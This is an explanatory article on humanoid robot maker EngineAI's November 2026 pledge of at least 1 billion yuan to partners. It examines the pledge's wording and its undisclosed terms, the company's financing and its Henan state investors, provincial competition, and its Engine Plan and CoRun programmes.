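# EngineAI's pledge of 1 billion yuan to humanoid robot partners

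## What was pledged on 25 November 2026

A humanoid robot has a body shaped roughly like a person's, usually with two legs and two arms. The shape is attractive because stairs, doors, tools and workbenches already suit it, so one machine could in principle do many different jobs in places where people work now. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, and in China the term is also the usual name for the whole industry. The maker of a humanoid supplies a body that can walk, balance and move its arms. Somebody still has to prepare it for a particular job, such as fetching parts in a factory, connect it to the customer's systems and keep it in repair. A maker's partners are the outside companies, universities and institutes that develop software, parts, services or uses for its robots.

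EngineAI (众擎机器人) makes humanoid robots in Shenzhen. IFA Berlin's exhibitor profile, *EngineAI Robotics Technology*, lists its founding date as October 2023. On 25 November 2026, the company held its first worldwide developer conference at a hotel in Shenzhen's Nanshan district for robot developers, university research teams and businesses. At the conference, founder and chief executive Zhao Tongyang announced that EngineAI and investment funds would provide at least 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) in support to partners who develop commercial uses for its robots.

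The pledge was one of several announcements on 25 November. EngineAI's release, *One Person Goes Fast, a Group Goes Far* (2026), followed on 29 November. The Chinese edition, 众擎机器人's *独行快，众行远* (2026), opens with the products announced on the 25th: two robot foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many robot tasks or bodies), an inspection package and a platform for controlling a robot's whole body remotely.

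### The wording

Zhao spoke in Chinese, and the published versions of the key sentence differ slightly. An early one is *众擎机器人：将联合河南省投资集团等，为生态伙伴提供不少于10亿元的产业支持* (2026), a one-paragraph wire item from the newspaper STAR Market Daily that the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) posted the same afternoon. In that version, EngineAI will join with Henan Investment Group, Yuanhe Chenkun and others to provide "not less than" 1 billion yuan of "industrial support" to outstanding partners.

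The next morning, the self-publishing platform of NetEase (网易) carried a longer article, *从技术深耕到生态共创，众擎携手产业伙伴探索具身智能规模化路径* (2026). It quotes Zhao directly as promising support of "not less than the 1-billion level". A few paragraphs later, the writer paraphrases the promise as support "on the scale of 1 billion", without the minimum.

Tao (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robot maker, funds pledge at least 1b yuan*, covered the conference from Shenzhen for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The article also gives the sum as "at least 1 billion yuan", so the minimum is well supported. "The 1-billion level" is still less precise than a sum in a contract would be. Speakers use such phrases to give an order of magnitude, and the quoted sentence does not include the word "yuan", so the currency has to come from the other two accounts.

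The accounts also differ on who is to pay. In the Chinese versions, EngineAI is acting together with several investors, and a direct quotation has Zhao speaking of industry funds "such as" Henan Investment Group and Yuanhe Chenkun. Henan Investment Group is a state-owned investor from Henan province, and its Huirong fund co-led EngineAI's $200 million financing round in April 2026, according to the news list in DoNews' *众擎机器人*. Yuanhe Chenkun is an investment firm. Tao wrote only of unnamed "industry funds" and, a few lines later, of "the fund", from which an English-speaking reader could easily conclude that a single fund of 1 billion yuan exists. None of the three accounts includes a statement from either investor.

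The 东方财富网 item on the pledge emphasizes support for technology companies, universities and research institutes that help develop commercial uses, but its wording does not exclude others, such as repair businesses or parts suppliers. Tao reported that Zhao had two kinds of applicant in mind in his speech: developers who had written code and wanted to try it on a real machine, and those who had a working product and were looking for their first customers. He offered both groups engineering help and access to robots, data and computing resources. Partners with something to demonstrate could also expect introductions to customers who had the same problem to solve.

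Zhao promised 1 billion yuan of "support", which is a broader term than "investment". He spoke of investment, which he said would give the partners a long-term stake in each other's success, but he also described a good deal of non-cash help that day.

### The sum in dollars

Tao's article mistakenly gives the 1 billion yuan as $210 million. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers Boost Industrial Investment to Support Embodied AI Partners* (2026), published twelve days before the conference, gives 1 billion yuan as $149.9 million, a rate of 6.67 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, $210 million would be 1.4 billion yuan, so Tao's figure overstates the pledge by 40%.

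The Global Times figure of $210 million implies a rate of 4.76 yuan to the dollar, far from the 6.76 the newspaper used in July. In *WAIC wraps up with $3.01 billion in expected deals*, Shen and Zhang (2026) converted 20.36 billion yuan of expected purchases at an AI conference into $3.01 billion. At the July rate, the pledge comes to $148 million. The $210 million figure is an error, while the small difference between $148 million and $149.9 million is ordinary movement in the currency.

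### From a pledge to money in a company

An industry fund invests to develop a chosen industry, in China often with state money. Most such funds are limited partnerships. Each investor signs an agreement to supply up to a fixed sum, and the total of these sums is the fund's committed capital. Most of the money stays in the investors' own accounts until the fund's manager needs it to back a company or meet expenses. The manager then issues a capital call, a notice that every investor must transfer a stated part of its commitment by a stated date. The money investors have transferred to the fund is its paid-in capital.

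The fund then invests, usually by buying new shares, so that the company gets the cash and the fund gets a stake. Some years later the manager sells the stake, either to another investor or on a stock exchange if the company has listed, and distributes the proceeds. An investor that ignores a capital call breaches its contract and may lose part of its interest in the fund, so a commitment is more binding than an expression of interest.

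A fund's committed capital can be much larger than the amount it has invested. In a hypothetical example, a fund has 1 billion yuan of committed capital and the manager calls 30% of it in the first year, so paid-in capital is 300 million yuan. The manager spends 20 million on fees and costs, invests 180 million in companies and keeps 100 million in the bank for the next deal. The press may correctly call this a 1-billion-yuan fund, although companies have received only 180 million yuan from it.

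A public pledge alone does not show whether the speaker has signed commitments or is describing money he hopes to raise. Zhao's sentence is in the future tense, and none of the three accounts mentions a signed agreement, a registered fund or a first recipient. This evidence supports calling the 1 billion yuan a pledge, but does not support reporting it as capital that EngineAI or its investors have committed.

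Help in kind, such as lending a robot, assigning an engineer for a month or giving a partner time on EngineAI's computers, need not go through a fund. It can be worth more to a small developer than cash, since a team with good software and no robot cannot test its work. But it is hard to value. EngineAI launched its PM01 humanoid in December 2024 at a starting price of 88,000 yuan, according to DoNews. Giving away a thousand of them would account for 88 million yuan of the pledge at that price, or less if EngineAI counted only what they cost to build. A three-month loan would be worth some fraction of the price, and that fraction would have to be estimated. Engineers' hours and the company's own data are also hard to value because they have no list price.

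### Terms not disclosed

Neither the wire item nor Tao's article says how long the support will last. The closest the longer Chinese account comes is Zhao's remark about planting seeds today for the great trees of the future. Other companies had been more specific that autumn. Yicai Global reported that the robot developer Galaxea AI and the investor Cathay Capital planned to invest 1 billion yuan over five years. The consumer robot brand 启元 (Qiyuan) set the same amount and period, and 中华网's *未来5年投入10亿元！启元机器人共建消费级机器人生态* (2026) lists its targets, including more than 1,000 partners and 10,000 applications. Such targets may be optimistic, but outsiders can check them in 2031.

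The share that each party will contribute is also missing. EngineAI might supply most of the billion, but there is some reason to expect it to supply very little, at least of the cash. The company raised $200 million in its April round, and 1 billion yuan would use up three quarters of that while EngineAI also has robots to build and engineers to pay. So either the funds will provide most of the money, or help in kind makes up much of the total, or the payments stretch over many years. ACN Newswire's *Zhipu, Jiangmen, QuantGroup and Other Investors Join Forces* (2026) announced another 1-billion-yuan investment vehicle for physical AI in October, and its headline at least identifies a fund and three of its backers.

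The division between cash and help in kind matters particularly for universities and research institutes, which Zhao included among the intended recipients. A public university has no shares to sell. An equity fund can invest in a company that a professor has started, but a university laboratory would need a grant, a research contract or the loan of a robot. Some of the support must therefore take a form other than equity investment if it is to reach all the intended recipients, but how much is unknown.

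The support is for "outstanding" partners, but the announcement does not include the selection criteria or name who will apply them. It is also unclear whether a partner must work only with EngineAI's machines. At the time, Tao interviewed a representative of Flykor, a software developer that adapts robots from several manufacturers, including EngineAI and its competitors Unitree Robotics and AgiBot. Such a company could be an ideal recipient because it already knows what customers ask for, or it could be ineligible because part of what it learns would benefit a rival. The accounts also contain no rules about buying EngineAI's robots in return for investment.

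Finally, it is unclear whether the money is new. By July 2026 EngineAI and others had set up an equity investment fund for embodied AI in Henan, according to the 证券时报 headline *众擎机器人等在河南新设具身智能股权投资基金*. If the 1 billion yuan includes money that fund was already going to invest, the pledge adds less than 1 billion yuan to partners' resources. EngineAI also presented two other schemes that day: the Engine Plan, a programme for developers, research, training and commercial partners, and CoRun, in which one team reproduces and extends another team's work on a real robot. The 1 billion yuan may or may not include the cost of the Engine Plan's tutorials, workshops and robot access.

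### What 1 billion yuan could pay for

Two of the missing terms, the period and the average size of an investment, are enough to change the meaning of the sum. Let *S* be the total, *c* the fraction of it that goes into companies as cash, *a* the average investment in one partner and *T* the number of years. The number of partners that receive an investment each year is then

*n* = *cS* / (*aT*)

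The table uses 1 billion yuan for *S* and the most favourable assumption about cash, that all of it goes into companies (*c* = 1). The investment sizes are illustrative because EngineAI has not given any.

| Average investment | Partners in total | Per year over 3 years | Per year over 5 years | Per year over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million yuan ($0.75 million) | 200 | 67 | 40 | 20 |
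| 20 million yuan ($3 million) | 50 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 million yuan ($7.5 million) | 20 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

With small investments over three years, EngineAI and the funds would back more than one new partner a week, a broad programme with room for many failures and for uses that nobody at the company had thought of. With large investments over ten years, they would back two a year, which is closer to a corporate investor choosing a few important suppliers. If half of the total were help in kind, every number in the table would halve, to as few as one partner a year. All of these outcomes are consistent with what Zhao said.

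Fund costs reduce the figures further. A manager that charged 2% of committed capital a year, a common rate, would take 100 million yuan from a 1-billion-yuan fund over five years. At an average investment of 20 million yuan, the fund could then back five fewer partners.

The share of a partner that an investment buys also depends on the partner's value. If a fund pays 20 million yuan for new shares, it ends up with 10% of a company worth 180 million yuan before the deal, or 40% of one worth 30 million. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes for decisions such as a merger or an increase in capital, so an ordinary shareholder with 40% can block them alone, while one with 10% cannot. A young robotics firm that sold the fund a 40% stake would therefore need the fund's agreement to raise more capital from anyone else.

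## EngineAI and its public investors in Henan

EngineAI's founder, Zhao Tongyang, started Dogotix, a maker of four-legged robots, in 2016, according to 李 (2026), in *前小鹏系创业者掌舵 百亿估值众擎机器人拟赴港IPO*. The electric-car maker XPeng bought Dogotix in 2020, and Zhao went on to lead the development of XPeng's humanoid, the PX5. He founded EngineAI in October 2023.

The new company became known for how its robots moved. Most earlier humanoids walked with bent knees, because a fully straight leg cannot extend further and leaves the robot fewer ways to correct its balance. EngineAI promoted its SE01 as the first humanoid with a natural human gait, and in early 2025 a video of a front flip brought the company wide attention. It launched the T800, its first full-size model for mass production, on 2 December 2025. The robot is 1.73 metres tall, weighs 75 kilograms and costs from 180,000 yuan, according to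 *Chinese Startup EngineAI Completes A1+ and A2 Funding Rounds, Launches Humanoid T800* (Sun, 2025). Its starting price is about twice that of the smaller PM01.

In February 2026 EngineAI announced a fighting league for humanoids, with a gold belt worth 10 million yuan for the champions. The opening bout was in Shenzhen that summer. At about the same time, 羊城晚报's *Giving humanoid robots an "AI brain" is key to future innovation* (2026) reported that a T800 had knocked Zhao down with a kick, to his delight. The league already works like a partner programme in a small way, because the T800 is its designated robot and the teams presumably compete mainly through the software they write for it.

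Kicks and flips test balance and joint strength, but they are poor evidence that a robot can do paid work. Zhao seems to agree, saying EngineAI was cutting back on rentals and performances in favour of jobs such as guiding shoppers, patrolling and simple logistics, which need little skill with the hands. He sees factories as a training ground and households as the final market.

EngineAI appears not to have published its unit sales, revenue or losses. In July 2025 it denied a rumour that production had stopped, DoNews reported, and promised regular updates on its progress. It would have to publish audited accounts before listing in Hong Kong. On 12 June 2026 Chinese media cited unnamed insiders who said that EngineAI had filed confidentially for a listing there. EngineAI did not answer 李's request for confirmation. It had become a joint-stock company in January, a usual step towards a listing.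 Another rumour was that Zhao would take over Senba Sensing, a listed company from his home city of Nanyang in Henan, to get EngineAI onto the stock market. Senba denied it in July, according to 证券时报.

If EngineAI is preparing a stock market listing, it has another reason to announce support for partners, because buyers of its shares would want to see other companies building products around its robots.

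### Financing, round by round

In May 2025, co-founder Ren Guowen hoped to raise 1 billion yuan towards the end of the year at a $1 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *EngineAI Targets $1 Billion Valuation as Chinese Robots Heat Up* (2025). EngineAI had raised nearly all of this by July. The table's 2025 figures come from DealStreetAsia's *China's humanoid robot maker EngineAI snaps over $139m in fresh funding* and The Robot Report's *EngineAI raises nearly $140M to develop legged, humanoid robots* (2025). The first-round figures come from 李, and the April 2026 figures come from Gasgoo's *Henan State-owned Assets + Luxshare Precision Jointly Invest*.

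| Announced | Round | Amount | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Angel | nearly 100 million yuan | SenseTime's investment arm, Highlight Capital |
| April 2025 | Pre-A | 200 million yuan | Stone Venture, of Dubai |
| July 2025 | Pre-A++ and A1 | nearly 1 billion yuan together | Rockets Capital (backed by XPeng); JD.com |
| December 2025 | A1+ and A2 | not disclosed | for A2: Huangpu River Capital, with Huirong and TH Capital |
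| April 2026 | B | $200 million (about 1.3 billion yuan) | Huirong, Luxshare Precision |

The table is incomplete. Sun counted eight rounds between mid-2024 and December 2025, and EngineAI did not disclose the amount it raised that December. The title of EngineAI's own release on Barchart, *1 billion financing empowers EngineAI T800 comes out in a big way*, seems to put the December amount at 1 billion yuan, but in the text that sum refers to the July rounds.

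The disclosed amounts total about 2.6 billion yuan, so the November 2026 pledge equals nearly two fifths of the money EngineAI is known to have raised. Paying even half of the pledge in cash would use more than a third of the April round while the company is fitting out a new factory. The more of the pledge the funds cover, the more cash EngineAI keeps for its own production.

### How the factory came to Zhengzhou

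Huirong, which co-led two of the rounds, is the fund management company of Henan Investment Group. Henan is an inland province about 1,200 kilometres north of Shenzhen, and Zhengzhou is its capital. When EngineAI announced Huirong's first investment in December 2025, it also announced a plan for a worldwide manufacturing centre in Zhengzhou.

*首批“河南造”众擎T800人形机器人正式下线* (曾, 杨 and 齐, 2026) lists three city investors that bought shares alongside Henan Investment Group, but does not give the amounts: two from Zhengzhou, including the investment company of its High-tech Zone, and one from Luoyang, the province's old centre of heavy industry. It also credits Henan Investment Group with steering the production base to the High-tech Zone.

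The April 2026 round valued EngineAI at more than 10 billion yuan. If all the money went into new shares, the 20 investors on Gasgoo's list together bought at most about 13% of the company. Huirong also holds shares from December, and the city investors have their own, but the public investors very probably hold a minority. Their influence depends more on what else they can offer. Henan Investment Group promised help with suppliers, uses for the robots and regional factories, while Luxshare, a large electronics manufacturer, offered its mass-production experience.

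The factory was due to start making T800s in the first half of 2026, according to a plan described in Henan Daily in early July. The first ones came off the line on 24 July, a little over three weeks late. *河南具身智能持续上新* (王磊彬, 2026), an article on the province's robot industry, puts the first phase at about 8,000 square metres, with space for inspecting parts, assembly, testing, shipping and repairs. Zhao told the reporter that the robots would go to customers in China, North America, Europe and South-East Asia. The coverage gives neither the number of robots in the first batch nor the factory's capacity.

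In May, EngineAI and other investors also set up a robot company in Henan with registered capital of 50 million yuan. By mid-year, EngineAI was building a site in the Henan city of Nanyang where robots can train for and demonstrate work in factories, hospitals, farms and warehouses. EngineAI can also build robots in Shenzhen, where it had set up a production line by December 2025.

### The July fund and the 1 billion yuan

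In July, EngineAI and others set up the Henan Huirong Embodied AI Equity Investment Fund, a limited partnership. 证券时报, drawing on a commercial database of company records, named only EngineAI among the contributors. The public usually learns more about such funds. When the robot maker Leju and state investors in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, set up a similar fund in June, DoNews' *乐聚机器人等在合肥成立具身基金* (2026) listed all four partners and the total of 50 million yuan.

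Six weeks later, 王磊彬 reported that an embodied AI equity fund of 250 million yuan had completed its filing, but did not name the fund. It is probably the Huirong fund, although nobody has confirmed this. The article's description matches the main words of the Huirong fund's name, and a later passage mentions the filing together with EngineAI's April round. A registration in July and a filing in August would also fit the order of procedures for a Chinese private fund. The fund first registers as a partnership, and once investors have signed up, its manager files it with the Asset Management Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body.

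A fund of 250 million yuan could make about a dozen investments of 20 million yuan each, before costs. EngineAI has not said whether the July fund counts towards the 1 billion yuan pledge. The overlap in parties and purpose suggests that it might, but Yuanhe Chenkun, the other investor in the pledge, has no known connection with the fund. Even if all 250 million yuan counted, EngineAI and the funds would still have to find another 750 million.

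On paper, Henan has enough money for that. 王磊彬 put the province's AI industry fund at 3 billion yuan, but robots are only one of its possible uses. Henan Investment Group's AI holdings also include a chip designer, a computing company and a speech-technology firm. 陈辉 and 王宁宁 (2026) report in *北京有创新 河南有场景* that by October the group had set up several AI and embodied AI funds, which had backed more than 20 projects.

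Huirong could also support partners without a new investment vehicle. In October 2026 it was the only investor in a funding round for Noitom Robotics, a company with roots in motion capture, according to 第一财经's *诺亦腾机器人完成Pre-A+++轮融资* (2026). Motion capture records how people move, and developers use the recordings to train humanoids, so a company like Noitom could become a partner. If EngineAI and the funds counted such investments towards the 1 billion yuan, they could reach the total partly through deals that Huirong would have made anyway.

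Huirong manages a fund of funds for Henan. A fund of funds invests mainly in other investment funds, whose managers then choose the companies. According to the application guide for the first group of these smaller funds, *河南省天使投资引导基金第一批子基金*, the province supplies the money from its budget, Henan Investment Group sets up the fund of funds, and Huirong selects the smaller funds. Their managers must have at least three senior staff with three years' experience each. The purpose is to draw private capital into young companies in Henan. The guide includes "risk tolerance" among its principles because many such companies will fail.

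Yuanhe Chenkun, known in English as Oriza FOFs ("funds of funds"), does similar work from another province. It belongs to Oriza Holdings, a state-owned investment group in Suzhou, near Shanghai. It invests mainly in venture capital funds but also directly in some companies. EngineAI's published investor lists do not include it, so the pledge may be its first public link with the company.

A fund of funds would most naturally contribute by investing in a new or existing fund for EngineAI's partners. That would add a second layer of management fees. It would also make double counting easy. If a fund of funds commits 300 million yuan to a 1 billion yuan fund, both managers may include the 300 million in their own totals, even though it is already part of the billion.

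The manager of an investment fund normally has the final say on its investments, subject to any rights the contributors have negotiated. If Huirong manages the July fund, as the name suggests, Zhao can recommend a partner but may not be able to guarantee it any money. Huirong also has to consider Henan's interests, so a promising developer in Shenzhen might have to open an office or workshop in Zhengzhou to get an investment.

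### Shares in place of tax breaks

Local governments in China have long competed for factories with cheap land and low taxes. In *深论丨“豫”见人形机器人新名片*, a commentary for Henan Daily, 于晴 (2026) presents EngineAI as an example of a newer method, in which the province's funds buy stakes in a company, sharing its risks and profits. Henan Daily is the newspaper of the provincial Communist Party committee, so the commentary is a good guide to how Henan justifies its policy, but not an independent assessment of it.

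Shares have an advantage over tax breaks. If Henan gives up 100 million yuan in taxes to attract a company, it cannot get that money back from the company later, however successful the company becomes. If it spends the 100 million on shares instead and their value triples, it can sell them for 300 million and invest in the next company. But Henan has to pay for shares in advance, whereas a tax break costs nothing until the company owes tax. If the company fails after Henan has bought shares, the province loses both the 100 million yuan and the factory.

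National policy has pushed provinces in the same direction. Since August 2024, China's rules on fair competition have barred local governments from giving selected companies tax breaks unless national law or the State Council, the country's cabinet, allows it. In January 2025 the State Council also told governments not to set up investment funds to attract companies. Henan's approach comes close to what that guidance forbids, since 曾 and colleagues credit the same state group with buying EngineAI's shares and bringing its factory to Zhengzhou. The province could answer that its funds invest for profit and that the factory makes commercial sense on its own.

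The commercial argument for Henan is based on suppliers, costs and customers. According to 于晴, the province makes 80% of China's domestically produced high-end bearings and 70% of its gas sensors, and Zhengzhou alone has more than 5,000 robot-related companies. Huirong wants EngineAI to develop parts with a Luoyang bearing maker and a Zhengzhou mining machinery maker. Companies interviewed for *实！一个机器人项目“投”出的新动能* (段伟朵 and 朱娟, 2026) also mentioned Henan's central location, cheap transport and large population of potential customers.

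SolarCleano, a Luxembourg firm that builds robots for cleaning solar panels in Zhengzhou, told 王磊彬 that Henan's suppliers could already provide 80% of the parts it needs. It buys only about 40% locally, because replacing existing suppliers takes time. This gap suggests that a factory can move to a province well before its supply chain does. EngineAI's local share could be lower, because humanoids need different and in some ways more demanding parts.

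Robot companies value what a state investor can bring besides money. At a meeting in Beijing in October 2026, one company asked Henan's state investors to combine an investment in its next financing round with orders, places to use its robots and a factory. Henan Investment Group already offers much of this. It helps young companies with their structure and with testing, growing ones with staff, money and orders, and mature ones with suppliers and custom-built factories, according to *豫粤携手谋“未来”* (陈辉, 2026). The group also led construction of a training ground where humanoids from different makers can practise tasks and collect data.

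A partner of EngineAI could benefit a good deal from such an investor. A developer of inspection software, for example, might get cash from Huirong, test its product in a Henan factory and perhaps gain that factory as its first customer. The danger is that the same public group would then have an interest in EngineAI, the partner and the sale between them.

As precedents, 于晴 cites Foxconn, which made Zhengzhou one of the world's main iPhone assembly sites, and the carmaker BYD. They show that Henan can host production on a very large scale. Electronics and cars contributed 6.4 percentage points of the 9% growth in Zhengzhou's industrial output in 2025. But Foxconn came to assemble a phone that millions of people were already buying, and BYD already had a large car business. EngineAI has yet to show comparable demand for the T800.

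陈辉 describes a closer precedent. In 2020 the Henan bus maker Yutong invested $200 million in WeRide, a Guangzhou developer of self-driving vehicles. They have since put a driverless minibus and two driverless street-cleaning vehicles into commercial use, and WeRide has listed on Nasdaq. An investor from Henan did help produce something that sells, but Yutong already knew buses and had customers for them. A provincial fund has to find that knowledge elsewhere.

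Shares in robot makers are also volatile. By September 2026 the share price of Unitree, probably the best known of China's humanoid makers, had halved after its listing. Huirong bought into EngineAI in April at a valuation of more than 10 billion yuan, and a similar fall would halve the value of its stake.

### Too many provinces with the same plan

In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, warned of overcrowding in the humanoid robot industry. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that China had more than 150 makers of these robots, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She wanted to prevent very similar products from flooding the market and leaving less room for research.

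The economic objection behind her warning is that each province has a reason to back a maker, because it gains if the successful one builds its factory there, but the country needs only so many factories. The makers may undercut each other's prices and have less to spend on research, and when the weaker ones fail, the provinces that backed them lose their money. Governors find it harder than private investors to stay out of an industry with too many competitors, because their province could end up with no robot industry.

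After the warning, investors put 93.5 billion yuan into embodied AI in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). Local governments were also building up their own funds. Hefei's was small, but Shenzhen's was 1.55 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Shenzhen establishes RMB 1.55 billion artificial intelligence and robotics industry fund* (2025).

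EngineAI draws on several local governments at once. Its shareholders include investment companies belonging to two Shenzhen districts. In June 2026 it set up a subsidiary in Shanghai with an industrial company from the city's Baoshan district. Three days after the first T800s left the Zhengzhou line, 羊城晚报, a newspaper from Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, presented the robot as a product of Guangdong's innovation system.

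Robot projects also duplicate one another within Henan. AgiBot, a larger rival, opened a factory in Xinzheng, part of greater Zhengzhou, and plans to make 4,000 robots a year there. According to 王磊彬, AgiBot shipped more than 5,100 humanoids in 2025, 39% of the world total. That puts the world market at about 13,000, so the Xinzheng factory alone could have supplied nearly a third of it. UBTech, another humanoid maker, is developing a robot district in Zhengzhou, and the state-owned manufacturer CITIC Heavy Industries has built its own humanoid in Luoyang. These plans depend on the market's rapid growth, which may be enough to absorb all of the output.

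Henan also has reason to want projects because investment outside property development grew by 4% in the first half of 2026, more slowly than a year earlier. But investment in high-technology industries rose by 16.8%. Officials who have to keep total investment growing will find it hard to turn away a robot factory just because another province has one.

The province's supporters answer that Henan and Guangdong do different work. Wu Fangzheng, who heads a robot industry alliance in the Guangdong area, described the division in September as research in the coastal cities and manufacturing in Henan. Ren Guowen similarly said that EngineAI was moving from prototypes to deliveries in quantity and could expand production in Zhengzhou. On this view, the Zhengzhou factory complements EngineAI's work in Shenzhen, and Henan does not need to create a competitor to the company.

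Zhou Chuangchuang, deputy director of an embodied AI laboratory led by Henan's provincial academy of sciences, told 王磊彬 that the province should not try to enter every part of the field. Zhou would start with factory robots, where Henan has a broad range of industries to learn from, and gradually expand into consumer uses.

Making parts is probably the safest speciality. A bearing maker in Luoyang already supplies AgiBot and Unitree and cannot keep up with demand, and its business could survive the failure of any one robot maker. Partners that adapt software to several makers' robots would also spread their risk. Huirong therefore has a reason to let the partners it backs work with EngineAI's rivals, even if EngineAI would prefer them not to.

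So far the province's plans are less selective than Zhou's advice. The department of industry intends to support most of the parts of a humanoid, including arms, hands, legs, motors, gears, controllers and sensors, in at least four cities. Henan has a stronger case than many provinces for manufacturing humanoids and their parts, but not for owning shares in a particular humanoid maker. Huirong, like any other investor, has to judge whether EngineAI will outlast most of its 150 or so competitors.

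## The case for paying partners to develop uses

EngineAI needs to find paid work for its robots to survive, and Zhao Tongyang defends the pledge by arguing that the company cannot find enough alone. He told the conference that every industry has thousands upon thousands of different customers, and that one company, or even several, would struggle to meet demand that large and scattered. According to the 网易 account, he asked partners to choose the field they know best, build their own products and win their own customers.

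Pan Wenqiang, the Flykor representative, told Tao that humanoids most lack real-world applications. Pan said each application needs a manufacturer to supply the machine, a developer to adapt the software to the job and a service company to keep the robot working after delivery. Li Qinglin of TurkeyBro, a community of embodied AI engineers, said that a single manufacturer would struggle to cover so many industries even with 10 billion yuan.

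The cost of adapting a robot explains much of the case for paying partners. Suppose a team spends 1 million yuan preparing the T800 to fetch parts in one type of factory. The robot costs 180,000 yuan and lasts for three years of 250 working days, so it costs 240 yuan a working day. If the team sells only one robot, the adaptation adds 1,333 yuan a day. If it sells 50 robots with the same software, the adaptation adds 27 yuan a day to each. A developer that stays in one industry has a fair chance of selling 50, while a maker that enters twenty industries has to pay for twenty adaptations and may sell only a few robots with each.

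The argument for paying partners, rather than just recruiting them, starts from a deadlock. Developers are reluctant to write software for a robot that few customers own, and customers are reluctant to buy a robot with little software. Zhao spoke of building a network effect, in which each new user or developer makes the robots more valuable to the others, but some developers or customers have to commit before the rest do.

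A developer whose work leads to more robot sales also creates profit for EngineAI that the developer cannot collect. If EngineAI earned 40,000 yuan on each T800 (an illustrative figure), it would recover a 5 million yuan payment to a developer after 125 extra sales. Without the payment, the developer gets none of that profit and may drop a project that would be worthwhile for the two companies together. The calculation works only if the buyers want the robots for their own reasons and would not have bought them without the developer's work.

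Most of the people making this case would gain from the payments. Zhao sells robots, Pan's company sells the adaptation work and could apply for the support, and more projects would mean more demand for TurkeyBro's engineers. Shi Fan, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the National University of Singapore, has no stated interest in EngineAI, although universities are among the intended recipients. Shi compared the approach to open-source development at Chinese AI companies. Shared tools let more teams build on existing work, and each new use exposes problems that a developer and the manufacturer can solve together. "I think it will definitely speed things up," he told Tao, referring to technical progress, which may or may not bring profits.

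Others in the industry favour a similar division of labour. Wang Xin, deputy chief engineer of the robot software developer Qizhi, wants leading companies to supply standard models and integrators to develop uses for them, according to Xinhua Daily's *万台机器人“入场”，江苏产业链正在“接单”* (2026). Qizhi sells software for that arrangement. Liu Ning, who heads a robotics institute at Jinan University, seems more independent. In People's Daily's *带着上下游，人形机器人加速跑起来* (2026), Liu agrees that large orders have not yet come partly because mature commercial uses are scarce. But Liu also blames weak sensors and actuators (the parts that move a robot's joints and hands), which a software partner cannot fix.

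A maker could also respond to scattered demand by developing one or two uses itself and ignoring the rest for now. The people who design the robot could then work beside those who adapt it, and the maker would keep all the profit. EngineAI is partly doing this. The inspection package it announced at the same conference covers everything from understanding the task to navigating a plant, taking the lift and detecting faults. An outside developer of inspection software for EngineAI's robots would therefore compete with its own supplier. Zhao did not say which uses EngineAI intends to keep for itself, and a sensible partner would want its contract to specify them.

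### From a borrowed robot to a customer

A team of five whose software for restocking shop shelves has worked only in simulation would first need a robot. The PM01 comes in commercial and education versions, according to DoNews, and even the cheaper one, which starts at 88,000 yuan, is a large purchase for a new company. The team may need two, since robots fall over and break.

The team then needs engineering help. Li Deping, who heads AI teaching at Jinan University, told People's Daily that the many linked joints of a humanoid magnify small differences, such as the tightness of a screw, until they visibly change how the robot walks or grasps. Engineers also have to tune movement and force separately for each model. An outside team could spend weeks finding a fault that an EngineAI engineer would recognise in an afternoon.

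EngineAI also offers data and computing. It plans to release a dataset of human movements and the weights of EngineAI-BFM, its model for whole-body movement. With the weights, which are the numbers a model has learned, developers can run the model and train it further. EngineAI trained the model on nearly 5,000 hours of human movement, and says it works on both the PM01 and the T800 and lets a robot carry more than 35 kilograms steadily. The company also plans to give developers software interfaces for perception, movement and avoiding obstacles, so the shelf-stocking team could concentrate on how the robot stocks shelves.

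EngineAI says its city navigation system has run stably for more than 200 hours in total, handling stairs, escalators and crowds. That is about 25 eight-hour shifts, enough for a developer to start building on the system but too little to show how often it would fail in a year of daily work.

Once the software works on a real robot, the team can demonstrate it. 曾 and colleagues reported that EngineAI opened a public showroom in Zhengzhou in July, with the T800 and PM01 in six settings. At the November conference, a robot scooped popcorn. A demonstration helps a buyer picture the use, but it is weaker evidence than a trial in the buyer's own shop, where the shelves are untidy and no EngineAI staff are there to help.

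The introductions to customers that Zhao promised would come at this stage, though they would not guarantee sales. For a small developer, they may be the most valuable part of the package, because a supermarket chain is more likely to meet a robot maker valued at 10 billion yuan than a five-person startup with a prototype.

An equity investment would pay the team's wages during what could be a long wait between the first demonstration and the first steady income. As a shareholder, EngineAI would profit even when the partner sold its software for other makers' robots, so it would have less reason to insist on exclusivity than if it gave the partner a discount on its own robots.

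Offering the support in this order would limit EngineAI's losses. If a hundred teams borrowed robots and ten produced something worth showing, the company would need to provide engineers for all hundred but invest in ten at most. However, the offer is mainly for developers. Zhao described no comparable route for the service companies that Pan considers equally necessary. A shop is unlikely to order a second robot if the first breaks and no one can repair it.

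### The Engine Plan and CoRun

The Engine Plan has four parts, covering developers, research, training and commercial partners. Zhao Feiyu, who runs EngineAI's partner programmes, gave the most detail about the developer part. Developers will get tutorials, toolkits and worked training examples, and EngineAI will hold technical meetings, hackathons and a tour of cities where people can try developing on a real robot. These are inexpensive ways to find capable teams. The 1 billion yuan fits best under the commercial part, although EngineAI has not formally connected the two.

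CoRun is EngineAI's attempt to measure whether shared work is useful. Open-source projects usually count downloads and stars (bookmarks users give projects they like). EngineAI objects that these figures measure how far code has spread, while robot software has value only when it works on a machine. Under CoRun, a new team must independently reproduce an existing result on a real robot and then add a new, verified contribution. The two steps together count as one co-creation unit, or CoRunit.

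Suppose a university laboratory publishes software that lets a T800 lift a standard crate from a pallet. The table shows how EngineAI's definition would apply to what might happen next.

| Event | CoRunits |
|---|---|
| A thousand developers download the software | 0 |
| A team in Wuhan repeats the result on its own T800 and stops there | 0 |
| A team in Chengdu repeats it, then adds a second size of crate, with verification | 1 |
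| A team in Xi'an tries to repeat it and fails | 0 |
| A warehouse company runs the original software, unchanged, on 200 robots | 0 |

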